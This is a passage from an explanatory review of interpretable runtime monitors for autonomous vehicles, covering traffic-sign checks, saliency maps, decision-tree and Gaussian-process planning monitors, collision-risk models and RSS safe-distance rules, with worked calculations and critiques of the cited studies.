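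In Kronenberger and Haselhoff's real data, only the priority-road sign was square with yellow as its main colour, so a network meant to recognise "square" could have learned "yellow" instead. To prevent this, they added artificial signs, including squares in other colours. Artificial signs made up about 39% of the final dataset. They also suggest that the rules could reject signs altered by graffiti, dirt or deliberate attacks, but their experiments do not test this.

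The strengths of the two designs could be combined. A separate network like the one in the pedestrian check could score the parts of a sign, and written rules could use those scores to decide. Engineers could then read the entire final step, and the verifier would not share layers with the classifier.

### Comparing saliency maps

Hacker and Seewig (2023), in *Insufficiency-Driven DNN Error Detection in the Context of SOTIF*, also monitor traffic-sign recognition. SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality". Its standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise because a function is not good enough for its task, even if nothing has broken, such as a network misreading a dirty sign.

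Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a monitor with several mechanisms, one of which uses saliency maps. Before release, engineers compute a typical map for each kind of sign. While the car drives, the monitor makes a new map by covering patches of the live image. It then computes the Euclidean distance between the live map and the stored map for that kind of sign:

distance = √ [ sum over all patches of (live value − stored value)² ]

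In a simplified example, an image is divided into four patches in a row, with a stop sign across the middle two. In the stored map, covering the patches lowers the score by 5, 40, 40 and 5 points. A live image gives 5, 35, 45 and 5. The distance is √(0² + 5² + 5² + 0²), or about 7, so the maps match. In another image, the network relies on a tree to the left of the sign, and the values are 60, 10, 5 and 5. The distance is √(55² + 30² + 35² + 0²), or about 72, so the monitor raises an alarm even if "stop" was the right answer.

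The distance is easy to check, but it can be large for harmless reasons. If the sign sits one patch further left, the values become 40, 40, 5 and 5, and the distance is about 49, even though the network is using the sign correctly. The monitor therefore needs images in which the sign is well centred, or a threshold so high that it misses some real faults.

The difference between the live saliency map and the stored one can also be small when the network is wrong. The Austrian and German comparison found that sign networks concentrate on the pictogram. Speed-limit signs all have their digits in the same place, so the typical maps for 30 and 80 should look much alike. If the network reads 30 as 80, it probably relied on the digits, and the live map may match the stored map for 80 quite well. Rudin's objection to saliency maps applies here because a map can show where the evidence was without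 showing why it supported one label over another. Checking whether the sign actually contains an 8 would be more useful for catching this error.

The method takes a lot of computing. With a 10-by-10 grid of patches, the monitor has to run the network 100 extra times for every sign, although it can process many of the covered images at once. Kuznietsov and colleagues call this trade-off between a monitor's performance and its use of time and computing power a major challenge for interpretable monitoring.

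*Insufficiency-Driven DNN Error Detection in the Context of SOTIF*, from Mercedes-Benz and the Technical University of Kaiserslautern, reports that the monitor handled every type of error studied and performed better than both an unmonitored network and earlier monitors. Kuznietsov and colleagues list the evaluation as a simulation. The comparison tested the whole monitor, so it does not show that the saliency check caused the improvement. A person can follow how the maps are compared, but the maps come from the black-box network being checked.

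Other saliency monitors are harder to interpret. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, a second model learns to predict from a saliency map whether a steering network will make an error. People can see the map, but the second model's predictions come without an explanation. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* combines saliency with a measure of image similarity to detect unfamiliar scenes. Unfamiliarity is only an indirect sign of error, because a network can handle an unfamiliar scene correctly and fail on a familiar one.

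### Sensor faults and internal faults

Fang and colleagues' 2023 monitor checks sensor data for anomalies before other modules use the data. According to Kuznietsov and colleagues, it makes each alarm interpretable by calculating how much each input contributed. Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on their own dataset.

Suppose a monitor squares each reading's deviation from its expected value, measured in units of normal variation, and adds the squares. If wheel speed deviates by 6 units, and satellite speed and acceleration by 1 each, the total is 36 + 1 + 1 = 38. Wheel speed contributes 95% of that total, so a mechanic would know to check the wheel-speed sensor first.

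The contribution identifies the unusual reading, which need not come from a broken sensor. If the wheels spin on ice, the wheel-speed sensor is working properly, but the car has lost grip. To trace an unusual reading to its cause, engineers need to know how anomalies arise. *Potential sources of sensor data anomalies for autonomous vehicles*, by some of the same researchers (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2024), surveys this subject.

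Whether the monitor is interpretable by design depends on the anomaly detector. In the invented example, the detector is a sum that anyone can check, so the contributions are the actual reason for the alarm. Kuznietsov and colleagues classify Fang's detector as subsymbolic, like a neural network, and its explanations as post-hoc, meaning calculated afterwards. In that case, the contributions describe the output of an opaque model and could have the same weaknesses as attribution methods such as SHAP. The monitor also checks data rather than another model's output, so it fits the review's definition only loosely. It is still a useful addition to the other designs, because a faulty camera could cause errors in both a detector and its verifier.

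*A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that looks for faults inside the vision network. It reads only a few hidden layers, in some cases just two, and uses a detection rule that people can follow. At best it reached about 96% precision and 98% recall. These figures can't be compared with those for the pedestrian check because the errors, networks and data differ.

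The pedestrian check uses quantities with familiar names, but a neural network computes them. A person can follow the rule in the monitor by Geissler and colleagues, but it is applied to the activity of a hidden layer, which has no everyday meaning. An engineer could learn from an alarm that a layer is behaving abnormally but not whether the car has misread a sign or a person.

### Occlusion labels and vision-language models

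*Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human-readable reason for unreliable perception by estimating how much of a sign is hidden, in five levels from 0% to 100%. It uses DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, and trains only a small set of added parameters to recognise occlusion. The estimate is meant to distinguish a detector's own failures from cases in which nobody could have read the sign.

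So far this is a tool for evaluation before release. It removes heavily hidden signs from the test so that they do not count against the detector. This measures the detector more fairly but may make the car look safer than it is, since missing a stop sign behind a lorry is just as dangerous when the test excludes it. Developers would need to report the excluded cases separately.

An occlusion estimate could be more valuable in a runtime monitor. The main ambiguity in the pedestrian check is whether half a person means a badly placed box or a person behind a car, and the estimate would help distinguish the two. It would also help the car choose how to respond to signs. If the attribute rules fail to find an 8 and the sign is 75% hidden, the car can wait for a better view. If the sign is fully visible, the classifier or the attribute scores are probably wrong. The estimate would still come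 from a large opaque network, so engineers would have to measure how often it is right before relying on it to explain a failed check.

Researchers have also begun to combine detectors with vision-language models, which produce text from images. A project report published by SafeTRANS lists a 2025 paper by Azarafza and colleagues that pairs the YOLO detector with the model Video-LLaVA and includes a person in the reasoning. It also lists a paper on adapting such models to damaged and degraded signs. Such a model could work without a fixed list of parts. For example, it might generate a description of a branch covering the second digit of a speed limit, even if nobody had written a rule for that situation.

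Under the 2024 definition, however, a vision-language model is not an interpretable verifier. It is usually a much larger black box than the detector, and a fluent sentence about a branch may not describe what produced its output. That sentence still needs to be checked against the image. In a car, a simpler verifier could look for the second digit, or the occlusion network could estimate how much of the sign is hidden. The system would then use the text to choose what to check, and a rule about digits or visibility to decide whether to accept the sign.

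## How have planned actions and predicted risks been checked with learned models?

Most learned checks on planning are decision trees trained on past runs labelled by outcome. A car can use such a tree to reject a plan and also to look for a correction, by searching the branches that describe situations that turned out well. Perception checks offer no similar way to find a correction, because a car cannot change what is on a sign.

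### A tree that proposes a correction

Di Franco and Bezzo (2020), in *Interpretable Run-Time Monitoring and Replanning for Safe Autonomous Systems Operations*, built a monitor of this kind for robots that noise and disturbances can push off their planned path. It has four steps:

1. Engineers collect a library of past trajectories, some safe and some unsafe.
2. A decision tree learns to predict from the vehicle's state whether it will become unsafe.
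3. During operation, the monitor runs the current state through the tree to get a verdict and the reason for it.
4. If the verdict is "unsafe", the monitor looks at the paths that end in "safe". The tests that the vehicle fails on such a path show what would have to change, and the vehicle plans an action that changes it.

The conditions in step 4 are counterfactual rules, because they describe how the verdict could have been different.

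Here is how this might work for a car following another on a motorway. Suppose engineers have 1,000 recorded runs, and 200 of them ended in a collision or near miss. To choose a test, the training algorithm measures how mixed a group of runs is, usually with the Gini index:

G = 1 − (share of safe runs)² − (share of unsafe runs)²

For all 1,000 runs, G = 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. The algorithm then tries a test on the time gap, which is the distance to the car in front divided by the following car's speed. Say 300 runs had a time gap under 1.2 seconds, and 180 of those were unsafe. Of the other 700, 20 were unsafe. The two groups have Gini indices of 0.48 and 0.06, and their average, weighted by size, is 0.18. The algorithm tries many tests and keeps the one that gives the lowest average.

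A planner proposes to stay 20 metres behind the car in front at 25 m/s. The time gap is 0.8 seconds, below the required 1.2 seconds, so the tree marks the plan as unsafe. At the same speed, the smallest change that passes is to widen the gap to 1.2 × 25 = 30 metres. The car must drop back 10 metres, which takes 5 seconds if it drives 2 m/s slower than the car in front.

The tree would also accept the 20-metre gap at 16.7 m/s, and many combinations in between. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² while the other car holds its speed, the braking car passes the test after about 1.6 seconds, with a gap of 24 metres and a speed of 20 m/s. It then has to let the gap grow to 30 metres before it returns to 25 m/s. Which correction is smallest depends on how the engineers weigh a metre of distance against a metre per second of speed.

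Of the 700 runs that the test classed as safe, 2.9% ended badly. The monitor described earlier rejected any plan with more than a 1% probability of danger, so if the training runs were typical of real driving, the 30-metre gap would fail that threshold too, and the car would need a longer gap. A small sensor error can also change the test's result when the car behind is exactly 30 metres away.

A deeper problem is that the tree has learned which runs ended well, but not what happens when a car moves between kinds of run. Drivers in the recordings may have kept long gaps mainly in light traffic. A car that brakes in heavy traffic to lengthen its gap may end up just ahead of a lorry, and the tree could not detect this if it had no input for the vehicle behind.

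Di Franco and Bezzo compare their tree-based monitor with reachability analysis, which calculates every state a vehicle could reach if disturbances stay within known limits. Reachability analysis can guarantee that a plan is safe, but it doesn't explain why a plan is unsafe or what to change. The tree explains both. However, because it was trained on a finite library, it can't guarantee that its corrections will keep the vehicle safe in conditions unlike those tested, although Di Franco and Bezzo say they always do. The tree could propose a correction, and reachability analysis could confirm that it is safe before the vehicle acts.

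The tests used simulations and flights with a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, among obstacles. They included disturbances that were absent from the training data, which made them more demanding. Still, they provide little evidence about cars, because a quadrotor can stop in the air and leave in any direction, while a car at motorway speed needs a long distance to stop and shares the road with drivers who react to it. The library of unsafe runs would also be harder to collect for cars. Developers can't crash cars on public roads for training data, so they have to simulate the crashes or use milder events, such as close passes.

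### Corrections the robot can carry out

A counterfactual rule is useful only if the vehicle can act on it. *Interpretable Run-Time Prediction and Planning in Co-Robotic Environments* (Peddi and Bezzo, 2021) addresses this problem for a wheeled robot that moves among people. Its monitor predicts whether the robot will interfere with a person, that is, make them deviate from their intended path.

For each person nearby, the monitor picks out the recorded encounters most similar to the current one and immediately trains a small tree on them. Peddi and Bezzo found that a single tree trained on all the data often gave inaccurate predictions and imprecise reasons, because much of the data was irrelevant to the current encounter. How similar the encounters must be is a matter of judgement. Requiring close similarity works well with plenty of data but leaves the tree too few examples when data is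 sparse.

The trees use eight inputs: the person's relative position in two directions and relative heading, the distance between person and robot and its rate of change, both speeds, and the robot's lane. In one simulated encounter, a person walked at 1.0 m/s while the robot moved at 0.6 m/s. The tree predicted interference because the distance between them was not growing by at least 0.24 m/s (it was shrinking by 0.43 m/s) and the person was less than 1.76 metres ahead, measured along the robot's direction of travel.

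Every change that would have reversed that verdict depended partly on the person's movement. The monitor therefore trained a second tree on encounters in which the person behaved similarly but the robot's speed and lane varied. This tree predicted no interference if the robot moved at under 0.25 m/s in either lane, or at 0.35 to 0.45 m/s.

The gap between those two ranges is odd, because the tree classes 0.2 and 0.4 m/s as fine but not 0.3 m/s. This could be correct if the slower robot passes behind the person and the faster one passes in front, but it could also result from a few unusual examples. The path through the tree does not show which explanation is right.

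From 0.6 m/s, the smallest correction would have been to slow to just under 0.45 m/s. The monitor instead selected a speed below 0.25 m/s because it ranks corrections by how consistent the examples at each endpoint are, not by the size of the change. For each endpoint, it multiplies the share of examples that contradict the endpoint's label by the Gini index, then selects the endpoint with the lowest product. This favours endpoints with few examples. An endpoint with five examples, all free of interference, scores 0 and ranks ahead of one where 198 of 200 examples are free of interference. But five interference-free examples out of five are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true interference rate of up to 45%.

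Peddi and Bezzo (2022), in *An Interpretable Monitoring Framework for Virtual Physics-Based Non-Interfering Robot Social Planning*, found a way to allow for this. They calculate the probability of no interference in a given state from

x = (good examples − bad examples) / all examples × min(1, all examples / N)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−4.5x))

N is the number of examples that the engineers consider sufficient. If N is 10, five good examples out of five give x = 0.5 and a probability of 90%, while 198 out of 200 give x = 0.98 and a probability of 99%. A state with no examples gets 50%. The monitor then trains its trees on data generated from these probabilities. It needs to store only the counts for each state, so it can keep learning from new encounters without its memory use growing.

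The 2022 monitor is also more clearly separate from the planner it checks. The planner models the goal as a spring that pulls the robot and people as springs that push it away. This takes very little computing, but the robot can freeze where the forces cancel out, or drift far from its path. The trees predict when the planner will interfere with someone and adjust its output only then. Because the planner is already a readable formula, the monitor mainly helps by predicting interference, rather than by making the planner easier to understand. The trees need only positions, headings and speeds, so engineers could in principle attach them to a neural planner. They would first need new training data, because the recorded encounters show how this particular planner affects people.

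When several corrections are available, this version weighs four aims: keeping a distance from people, staying on the robot's own path, not diverting others, and holding the target speed. Engineers set the weights. In a car, those weights would need as much scrutiny as the tree, because a heavy weight on speed could lead the system to choose the correction that leaves the least room.

In the 2021 design, a correction describes what the robot should already have been doing, so the robot has to catch up with an imaginary "ghost" vehicle that has been following the corrected plan. A small robot can do this quickly, but a car that should have started to slow down two seconds ago may no longer be able to catch up. The monitor also adds new encounters to its data as it runs, which helps it adapt but means that the monitor in use is no longer the one engineers tested before release. For a car, developers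 would probably collect the new data, retrain the trees offline and test them again.

Peddi and Bezzo tested the 2021 monitor in simulation and on a wheeled robot, and the 2022 monitor on ground and aerial robots. Interference is a mild failure, defined in the 2021 simulations as coming closer to a person than a set distance, so avoiding it is not direct evidence about collisions at road speeds.

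### Scenes unlike the training data

A decision tree gives a verdict for any input, however far it is from the training data. If no training run was faster than 30 m/s, a car at 45 m/s reaches the same endpoint as an otherwise identical car at 30 m/s, with the same stated confidence. The small local trees reduce this problem because a search that finds few similar encounters is a warning that the verdict may be unreliable.

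A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts a value from similar examples and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The uncertainty grows as the new case becomes less like the examples. Suppose the method predicts that wind will push a drone 0.4 metres off its path, and an obstacle stands 0.7 metres from the path. In familiar conditions, the standard deviation might be 0.1 metres. The monitor adds two standard deviations to the prediction, which gives 0.6 metres, and accepts the plan. In unfamiliar conditions, the standard deviation might be 0.3 metres, so the monitor allows for 1 metre of drift and rejects the plan.

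Gall and Bezzo (2021), in *Gaussian Process-based Interpretable Runtime Adaptation for Safe Autonomous Systems Operations*, brought Gaussian processes into this line of work for vehicles in unstructured environments. Kuznietsov and colleagues group this method with Di Franco and Bezzo's tree as methods that select actions with readable symbolic rules. Yel and Bezzo, from the same laboratory, had earlier used Gaussian processes in *Fast Run-time Monitoring, Replanning, and Recovery for Safe Autonomous System Operations* to speed up reachability analysis, so that a vehicle can predict its future states even when it temporarily loses sensor readings. Peddi and Bezzo (2023), in *A Decision Tree-based Monitoring and Recovery Framework for Autonomous Robots*, returned to trees and addressed the uncertainty in the trees' decisions.

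A Gaussian process is harder to interpret than a decision tree. It predicts by weighting training examples, so an engineer can look up which past runs most influenced a prediction, but it does not produce a short rule such as "time gap under 1.2 seconds". A tree would have to supply the reason, and the Gaussian process could indicate whether the scene is similar enough to past runs to trust that reason.

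### Learning where a driving system works

A related kind of monitor checks the driving conditions instead of the vehicle's movement. Developers specify an operational design domain for every automated driving system, meaning the conditions in which it must work safely, such as dry motorways in daylight. For a neural network, they often cannot define the exact limits of those conditions. For example, a lane-keeping network may fail on an unfamiliar colour of road marking that nobody thought to exclude.

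Torfah and colleagues developed a method for learning the boundary, which Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, sets out and tests. A set of observations belongs to the domain if no possible continuation over the next d time steps breaks the safety rule. The monitor receives the most recent observations and predicts whether they belong. It learns in a loop:

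1. Engineers simulate many drives with the driving system and label each stretch by whether a violation followed d steps later.
2. A decision tree learns to predict the label from quantities a real car could measure.
3. Engineers run the simulator again and collect the cases where the tree is wrong, both missed violations and false alarms.
4. They add these cases to the training data and repeat.

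Step 2 excludes inputs that exist only in the simulator, such as the exact position of every car. This matters because some conditions that determine whether a network works are hard or expensive to measure on the road. Cluitmans also describes other work in which Torfah's group trained several trees and either took a majority vote or chose the action with the least risk.

The prediction horizon d has to suit the fallback. In Cluitmans's tests, the fallback was to brake. A car moving at speed v covers v × d metres in d seconds and needs v²/(2b) metres to stop if it brakes at b. To stop before a stationary obstacle, it needs

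d > v / (2b)

At 15 m/s with braking of 5 m/s², a monitor's prediction horizon must exceed 1.5 seconds for the car to stop in time. At 30 m/s, it must exceed 3 seconds, so a monitor with a 2-second horizon could predict every collision and still not prevent any. Cluitmans therefore counted the runs that ended in a collision with the monitor installed, as well as the collisions the monitor failed to predict.

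False alarms were harder to count because, once the car has braked, the run no longer shows whether it would have collided. Cluitmans instead reports the share of runs with an alarm, which is informative only when compared with the share that would have ended in a collision without the monitor.

The tests used three simulated scenes of increasing complexity, each with one moving car and one parked car. In the simple scenes, the trees kept collisions very rare and the alarm rate stable. As the scenes became more complex, the trees overfitted their training data and raised far more alarms than the number of collisions justified. Cluitmans concludes that complex scenes require other kinds of classifier. The work is a bachelor's thesis that tested one variant of the method, and better training might have helped. Even the hardest scene was much simpler than a city street, though, so the result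 is a reason to doubt that a small tree could handle one.

A monitor of this kind fits the 2024 definition loosely. It predicts whether the driving system will fail under the current conditions but does not examine the path the system proposes, so two different plans in the same conditions get the same prediction.

### Collision risk in recorded traffic

Simulated crashes are only as realistic as the simulator. Nahata, Omeiza and colleagues (2021) instead trained tree-based models on real traffic data in *Assessing and Explaining Collision Risk in Dynamic Environments for Autonomous Driving Safety*. They used 300 scenes of about 25 seconds each from a 1,118-hour dataset that 20 automated Lyft cars recorded.

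The models score the risk that each nearby car, cyclist or pedestrian poses to the automated car. Their inputs include distances, speeds, accelerations, the direction each road user faces, and the automated car's rate of turn and target position. Two other groups of inputs extend simple time-to-collision.

Simple time-to-collision assumes a constant closing speed. Nahata and colleagues add a version with constant acceleration, which solves

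gap − c × t − ½ × a × t² = 0

where c is the closing speed and a is the rate at which it increases. For a 30-metre gap closing at 10 m/s, the time falls from 3 seconds to 2.4 if the closing speed grows by 2 m/s every second. If it shrinks by 2 m/s every second, the equation has no solution, because the vehicles come within 5 metres of each other after 5 seconds and then separate. The model then receives the time of closest approach.

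Neither version accounts for direction, so two cars whose paths cross could be given a short time even if one passes well before the other. The second group of inputs, the loom rates, helps with this by measuring how fast the directions to the other vehicle's left and right edges change, as seen from seven points on the automated car. If the left edge moves left and the right edge moves right, the vehicle is filling more of the view and may be on a collision course. If both edges move the same way, it is passing by.

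The dataset contained no convenient supply of collisions, so Nahata and colleagues labelled a road user as high risk if it was within 10 metres 1, 3 or 5 seconds later. They also trained models to predict a continuous score that falls as the future distance grows. They compared a single tree with a random forest for each task:

| Time ahead | F1, tree | F1, forest | AUC, tree | AUC, forest | R², tree | R², forest |
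|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 3 seconds | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| 5 seconds | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.75 |

F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random high-risk case above a random low-risk one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Both evaluate the yes-or-no predictions, while R² evaluates predictions of the continuous score.

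For the yes-or-no task, the readable tree is nearly as good as the forest. For the continuous score it is much worse, because a tree can output only as many different values as it has endpoints. A monitor that only has to accept or reject could therefore use the single tree at little cost. (The same table of results lists identical error values for different time horizons, to six decimal places, which looks like a copying mistake. The measures above do not have this problem.)

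The scores are weaker evidence about collisions. A car waiting beside another at a traffic light counts as high risk because it is within 10 metres and will still be there in a second. In one scene that Nahata and colleagues explain in detail, the automated car was practically stationary. The forest relied most on the current distance and the time-to-collision, and much of its accuracy may come from nearby objects tending to stay nearby. Nahata and colleagues do not report a comparison with a rule that uses only the current distance, which would show whether this is the case.

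They also do not say whether they kept all the examples from a scene together when they split the data into training and test sets. The 300 scenes produced about 570,000 examples, almost 1,900 each, and many of these must be nearly identical. If nearly identical examples were in both sets, the test was too easy.

The models were less accurate for pedestrians (R² = 0.64) than for cars (R² = 0.75). Nahata and colleagues suggest that pedestrians are harder to observe, that their speeds are harder to estimate, and that loom rates work better for larger, rectangular objects. Because pedestrians are the most vulnerable road users, a verifier that is less accurate for them would need a lower alarm threshold for them.

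### Reasons that the car cannot act on

Nahata and colleagues turn the path through a decision tree into a sentence that explains the score. For a forest, they pick one tree to represent the rest. If the forest predicts a continuous score, they pick the tree with the median output, so the sentence describes only one of the many trees that contribute to the prediction. They then find the nearest endpoint with the desired outcome and report which test results would have to change to reach it.

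In the scene with the stationary car, a forest predicted that the risk for another vehicle would be 0.49 one second later. The prediction was based on that vehicle's speed of under 5.2 m/s, the automated car's speed of almost zero, and one of the loom rates. According to the counterfactual rule, for the risk to fall below 0.3, the other vehicle would have to travel at more than 6.8 m/s and a different loom rate would have to be positive. When the team set the vehicle's speed to 7 m/s and ran the model again, the risk fell to 0.26. This is a sound way to test the rule against the model, but not against real traffic.

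However, the automated car cannot make the other vehicle speed up. Another example is even less practical, since the risk would become low only if the other vehicle travelled at over 23.5 m/s, about 85 km/h. Peddi and Bezzo's second tree avoids such advice by varying only the robot's own speed and lane. Nahata's models could do the same, because they include the position the car is heading for. In the forecast for 5 seconds ahead, the suggested change was to that position, and it lowered the predicted risk from 0.39 to 0.28.

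This input is also the models' only clear link to a planner. Engineers could enter two proposed destinations and compare the risk of each. Nahata and colleagues intend their explanations mainly for developers and did not test an alarm or a response. Tian and Shi (2025), in *Context-aware Risk Assessment and Its Application in Autonomous Driving*, criticise earlier work for producing risk indicators without integrating them into a driving system. Their index calculates a separate risk for each direction around the car and uses it to adjust the control commands in real time. It starts from formulas for safe distances instead of training on labelled outcomes, so it is more like written rules than the tree monitors are.

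### Collisions in emergency braking

In *Analyzing Inter-Vehicle Collision Predictions during Emergency Braking with Automated Vehicles*, Gorospe, Hasan and colleagues (2023) trained models on simulated collisions to predict whether any vehicle in a line will hit another. They simulated lines of 7 to 12 automated vehicles that follow each other closely and then brake in an emergency.

The researchers tested three ways of keeping the gap between vehicles. With adaptive cruise control, each vehicle measures the distance to the one ahead by radar. With cooperative cruise control, it also receives radio messages from that vehicle. In a platoon, it receives messages from both the vehicle ahead and the leader, and the gaps can be as short as 3 metres. The models for the radar version had four inputs: time gap, deceleration, speed and the number of vehicles. The models for the two radio versions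 had ten, including how many other vehicles were nearby and how often those vehicles sent messages, because a crowded radio channel delays the warning to brake.

Gorospe and colleagues report precision and recall for a quarter of the simulated runs that they had held back for testing. All their recall figures fit whole numbers of collisions (144, 53 and 45), from which the number of errors follows by arithmetic:

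| Way of keeping the gap | Collisions in the test | Tree: missed / false alarms | Forest: missed / false alarms | Neural network: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar only | 144 | 1 / 151 | 13 / 14 | 8 / 8 |
| Radio from the vehicle ahead | 53 | 11 / 4 | 5 / 4 | 4 / 6 |
| Radio from the vehicle ahead and the leader | 45 | 3 / 47 | 4 / 2 | 2 / 2 |

For the radar version, the tree has the highest recall, 99.3%, which Gorospe and colleagues give as a reason to prefer it in a safety-critical system. But its precision is 48.6%, so more than half of its alarms are false. The neural network misses seven more collisions than the tree but raises 143 fewer false alarms. These figures compare the models at one alarm threshold each. With a lower threshold, the network might catch as many collisions as the tree and still raise fewer false alarms. In the platoon, the neural network has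 both higher recall and higher precision than the tree.

The tree for the radar version has only eight endpoints, and its rules for a collision fit in three lines:

- The vehicles brake at 4.5 to 5.5 m/s², and the time gap is at most 0.35 seconds.
- They brake at 5.5 m/s² or more, and the time gap is at most 0.65 seconds.
- They brake at 7.5 m/s² or more, the time gap is between 0.65 and 0.85 seconds, and the speed is at least 75 km/h.

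The published text gives the last figure in metres per second, but the simulated speeds show that it must be in km/h. The car from the earlier example, with a time gap of 0.8 seconds at 25 m/s (90 km/h), would fall under the third rule. The tree would predict a collision if the vehicles had to brake at 8 m/s², but not at 6 m/s². To avoid the collision, the car could lengthen its time gap to just over 0.85 seconds.

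That figure is less precise than it looks. Gorospe and colleagues list simulated gaps of 0.8 and 1.0 seconds but none in between, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. A car using the rule should take 1.0 seconds as its limit, since that is the shortest safe gap they list.

For the version with messages from the vehicle ahead, the tree has a single test. It predicts a collision if nearby vehicles send messages every 10 milliseconds or more often. In the simulations, 87% of such runs ended in a collision. The test is easy to understand, but the car can't control how often its neighbours transmit. It could respond by keeping a longer gap, although the tree includes neither this response nor the length of gap needed.

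The tests on a path through a decision tree are conditions for its prediction and not necessarily causes of a crash, even in a tree with only seven endpoints. One of the platoon's rules predicts a collision if, among other conditions, the platoon has nine vehicles or fewer. But Gorospe and colleagues explain that longer platoons are probably more dangerous, because messages from the leader take longer to reach vehicles further back. The test on platoon size is there because of the order in which the algorithm divided the data, and it makes sense only together with the other branches.

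Gorospe and colleagues propose installing the trained models in vehicles, where they would recommend speeds, gaps and braking rates. The models could run continuously, before anyone needs to brake, because they check whether the vehicles could brake hard at that moment without colliding. The researchers did not test whether vehicles that follow the recommendations have fewer crashes.

### Accident predictors that use cameras

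All of these trees use a list of measured quantities as input. Kuznietsov and colleagues point out that such methods ignore visual cues. A ball rolling out between parked cars is a good reason to slow down, but it may never appear in the list of road users. Several methods in the review therefore predict accidents directly from video.

DRIVE, by Bao and colleagues (2021), has two stages. The first produces saliency maps that combine attention to a particular region with attention to the whole scene. In the second, a software agent trained by reinforcement learning repeatedly predicts the probability of an accident and the point where a person would look next. That point affects which details the agent processes, so the agent has to balance exploring the scene against watching its most suspicious part. The team tested DRIVE on recorded accidents.

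The accident predictor by Karim and colleagues (2022) makes its heat map with Grad-CAM. The last image-processing layer of a network contains many filters, each with a map of where it responded. Grad-CAM weights each map by how strongly the predicted probability depends on that filter, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive values. If a filter that responds to a lorry raises the probability, the lorry is highlighted on the heat map. As with other saliency maps, an engineer can't tell from the heat map whether the network reacted to the lorry's speed, position or colour.

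Chen and colleagues (2023) used deep reinforcement learning to train a highway planner with an attention mechanism, which assigns a weight to each part of the input. The weights add up to 1. A planner might give 0.7 to a lorry ahead, 0.2 to a car in the next lane and 0.1 to everything else. The weight of 0.7 does not show whether the lorry made the planner more or less likely to change lanes. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that attention weights are inconsistent and can give a plausible explanation that is not the real one.

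All three use a deep network to calculate the verdict, so none has an interpretable verifier. The review discusses Chen's planner alongside the decision-tree methods, but its summary table lists the planner's explanation as importance scores, which fits an attention mechanism better.

The two accident predictors also cannot tell a good plan from a bad one, because the planner's proposed action is not among their inputs. Given the same video up to that moment, they would give the same probability whether the planner proposed braking or accelerating. They can still warn that a scene is dangerous. Chen's system appears to choose the actions itself, so there is no separate output for it to check.

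A monitor could still use a camera-based predictor's output as one input to a readable decision tree. The tree might require a longer gap whenever the predicted probability of an accident exceeds 30%. An engineer could then see that the video-based prediction triggered the requirement and check the heat map for a clue to why, but would have to examine the recording to find out whether there was any danger.

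## Can written rules and logic serve as the verifier?

Written rules can serve as the verifier, and they fit the 2024 definition more closely than most of the learned models in the review. An engineer can read every quantity in a rule and recalculate the verdict by hand. But a rule depends on perception for its numbers, and the people who wrote it may have overlooked a danger or set limits so cautious that a car can hardly drive while obeying them.

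### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in 2017. Its best-known rule gives the smallest safe gap behind another car in the same lane:

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rule assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The rear car keeps accelerating at rate a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at only b_min. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

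Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and can count on braking at 4 m/s². The front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². Then

- distance during the response time = 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m
- braking distance of the rear car, now at 21 m/s = 21² / 8 = 55.1 m
- braking distance of the front car = 20² / 16 = 25 m
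- required gap = 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m

If a planner proposes to follow at 35 metres, the monitor rejects the plan because the gap is 5.4 metres too short. In the case the rule guards against, the rear car would hit the stopped front car at about 6.6 m/s (24 km/h).

An engineer can trace the whole 5.4-metre shortfall to the allowance for half a second of acceleration. The stopping-distance rule that Prebet and colleagues proved assumes instead that the rear car holds its speed until it responds, and with these figures it gives exactly 35 metres. If the planner can guarantee that the car won't accelerate, the engineer could set a to zero and accept the plan. A decision tree that had learned a limit of 1.2 seconds from past runs would not show where that limit came from.

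### Why the review may have missed such monitors

The RSS formula is interpretable by design, and it meets the rest of the definition if a car uses it to reject another model's unsafe plans.

The review's search could easily have missed such monitors, because engineers who write safety rules usually describe their work as verification. *Online Verification Enabling Approval of Driving Functions* (Stahl and Diermeyer, 2021) describes a module that checks every trajectory from a race car's planner against explicit safety requirements. Its abstract and keywords mention autonomous vehicles, safety and formal verification, but the search also required a word for explanation or interpretation, and they contain none. The closest is "non-transparent", which describes software the module might have to check.

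By contrast, the review's one paper on anomalies across the vehicle appears to be *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), which has "Explaining" in its title and describes a monitor that also uses symbolic rules. The count of 13 monitoring papers therefore probably understates how much research fits the definition.

### Rules about time

The RSS formula applies to a single moment, so it can unfairly count a violation when another driver cuts in. The gap is suddenly too short, and the car behind needs a few seconds to drop back. A rule that allows for this has to refer to time, and engineers write such rules in temporal logic.

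Signal temporal logic is a version for measured quantities. It gives each rule a robustness score, which is positive if the rule holds with room to spare and negative if the car has broken it. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, set out how to calculate the score:

- for "A and B", take the smaller of the two scores
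- for "A or B", take the larger
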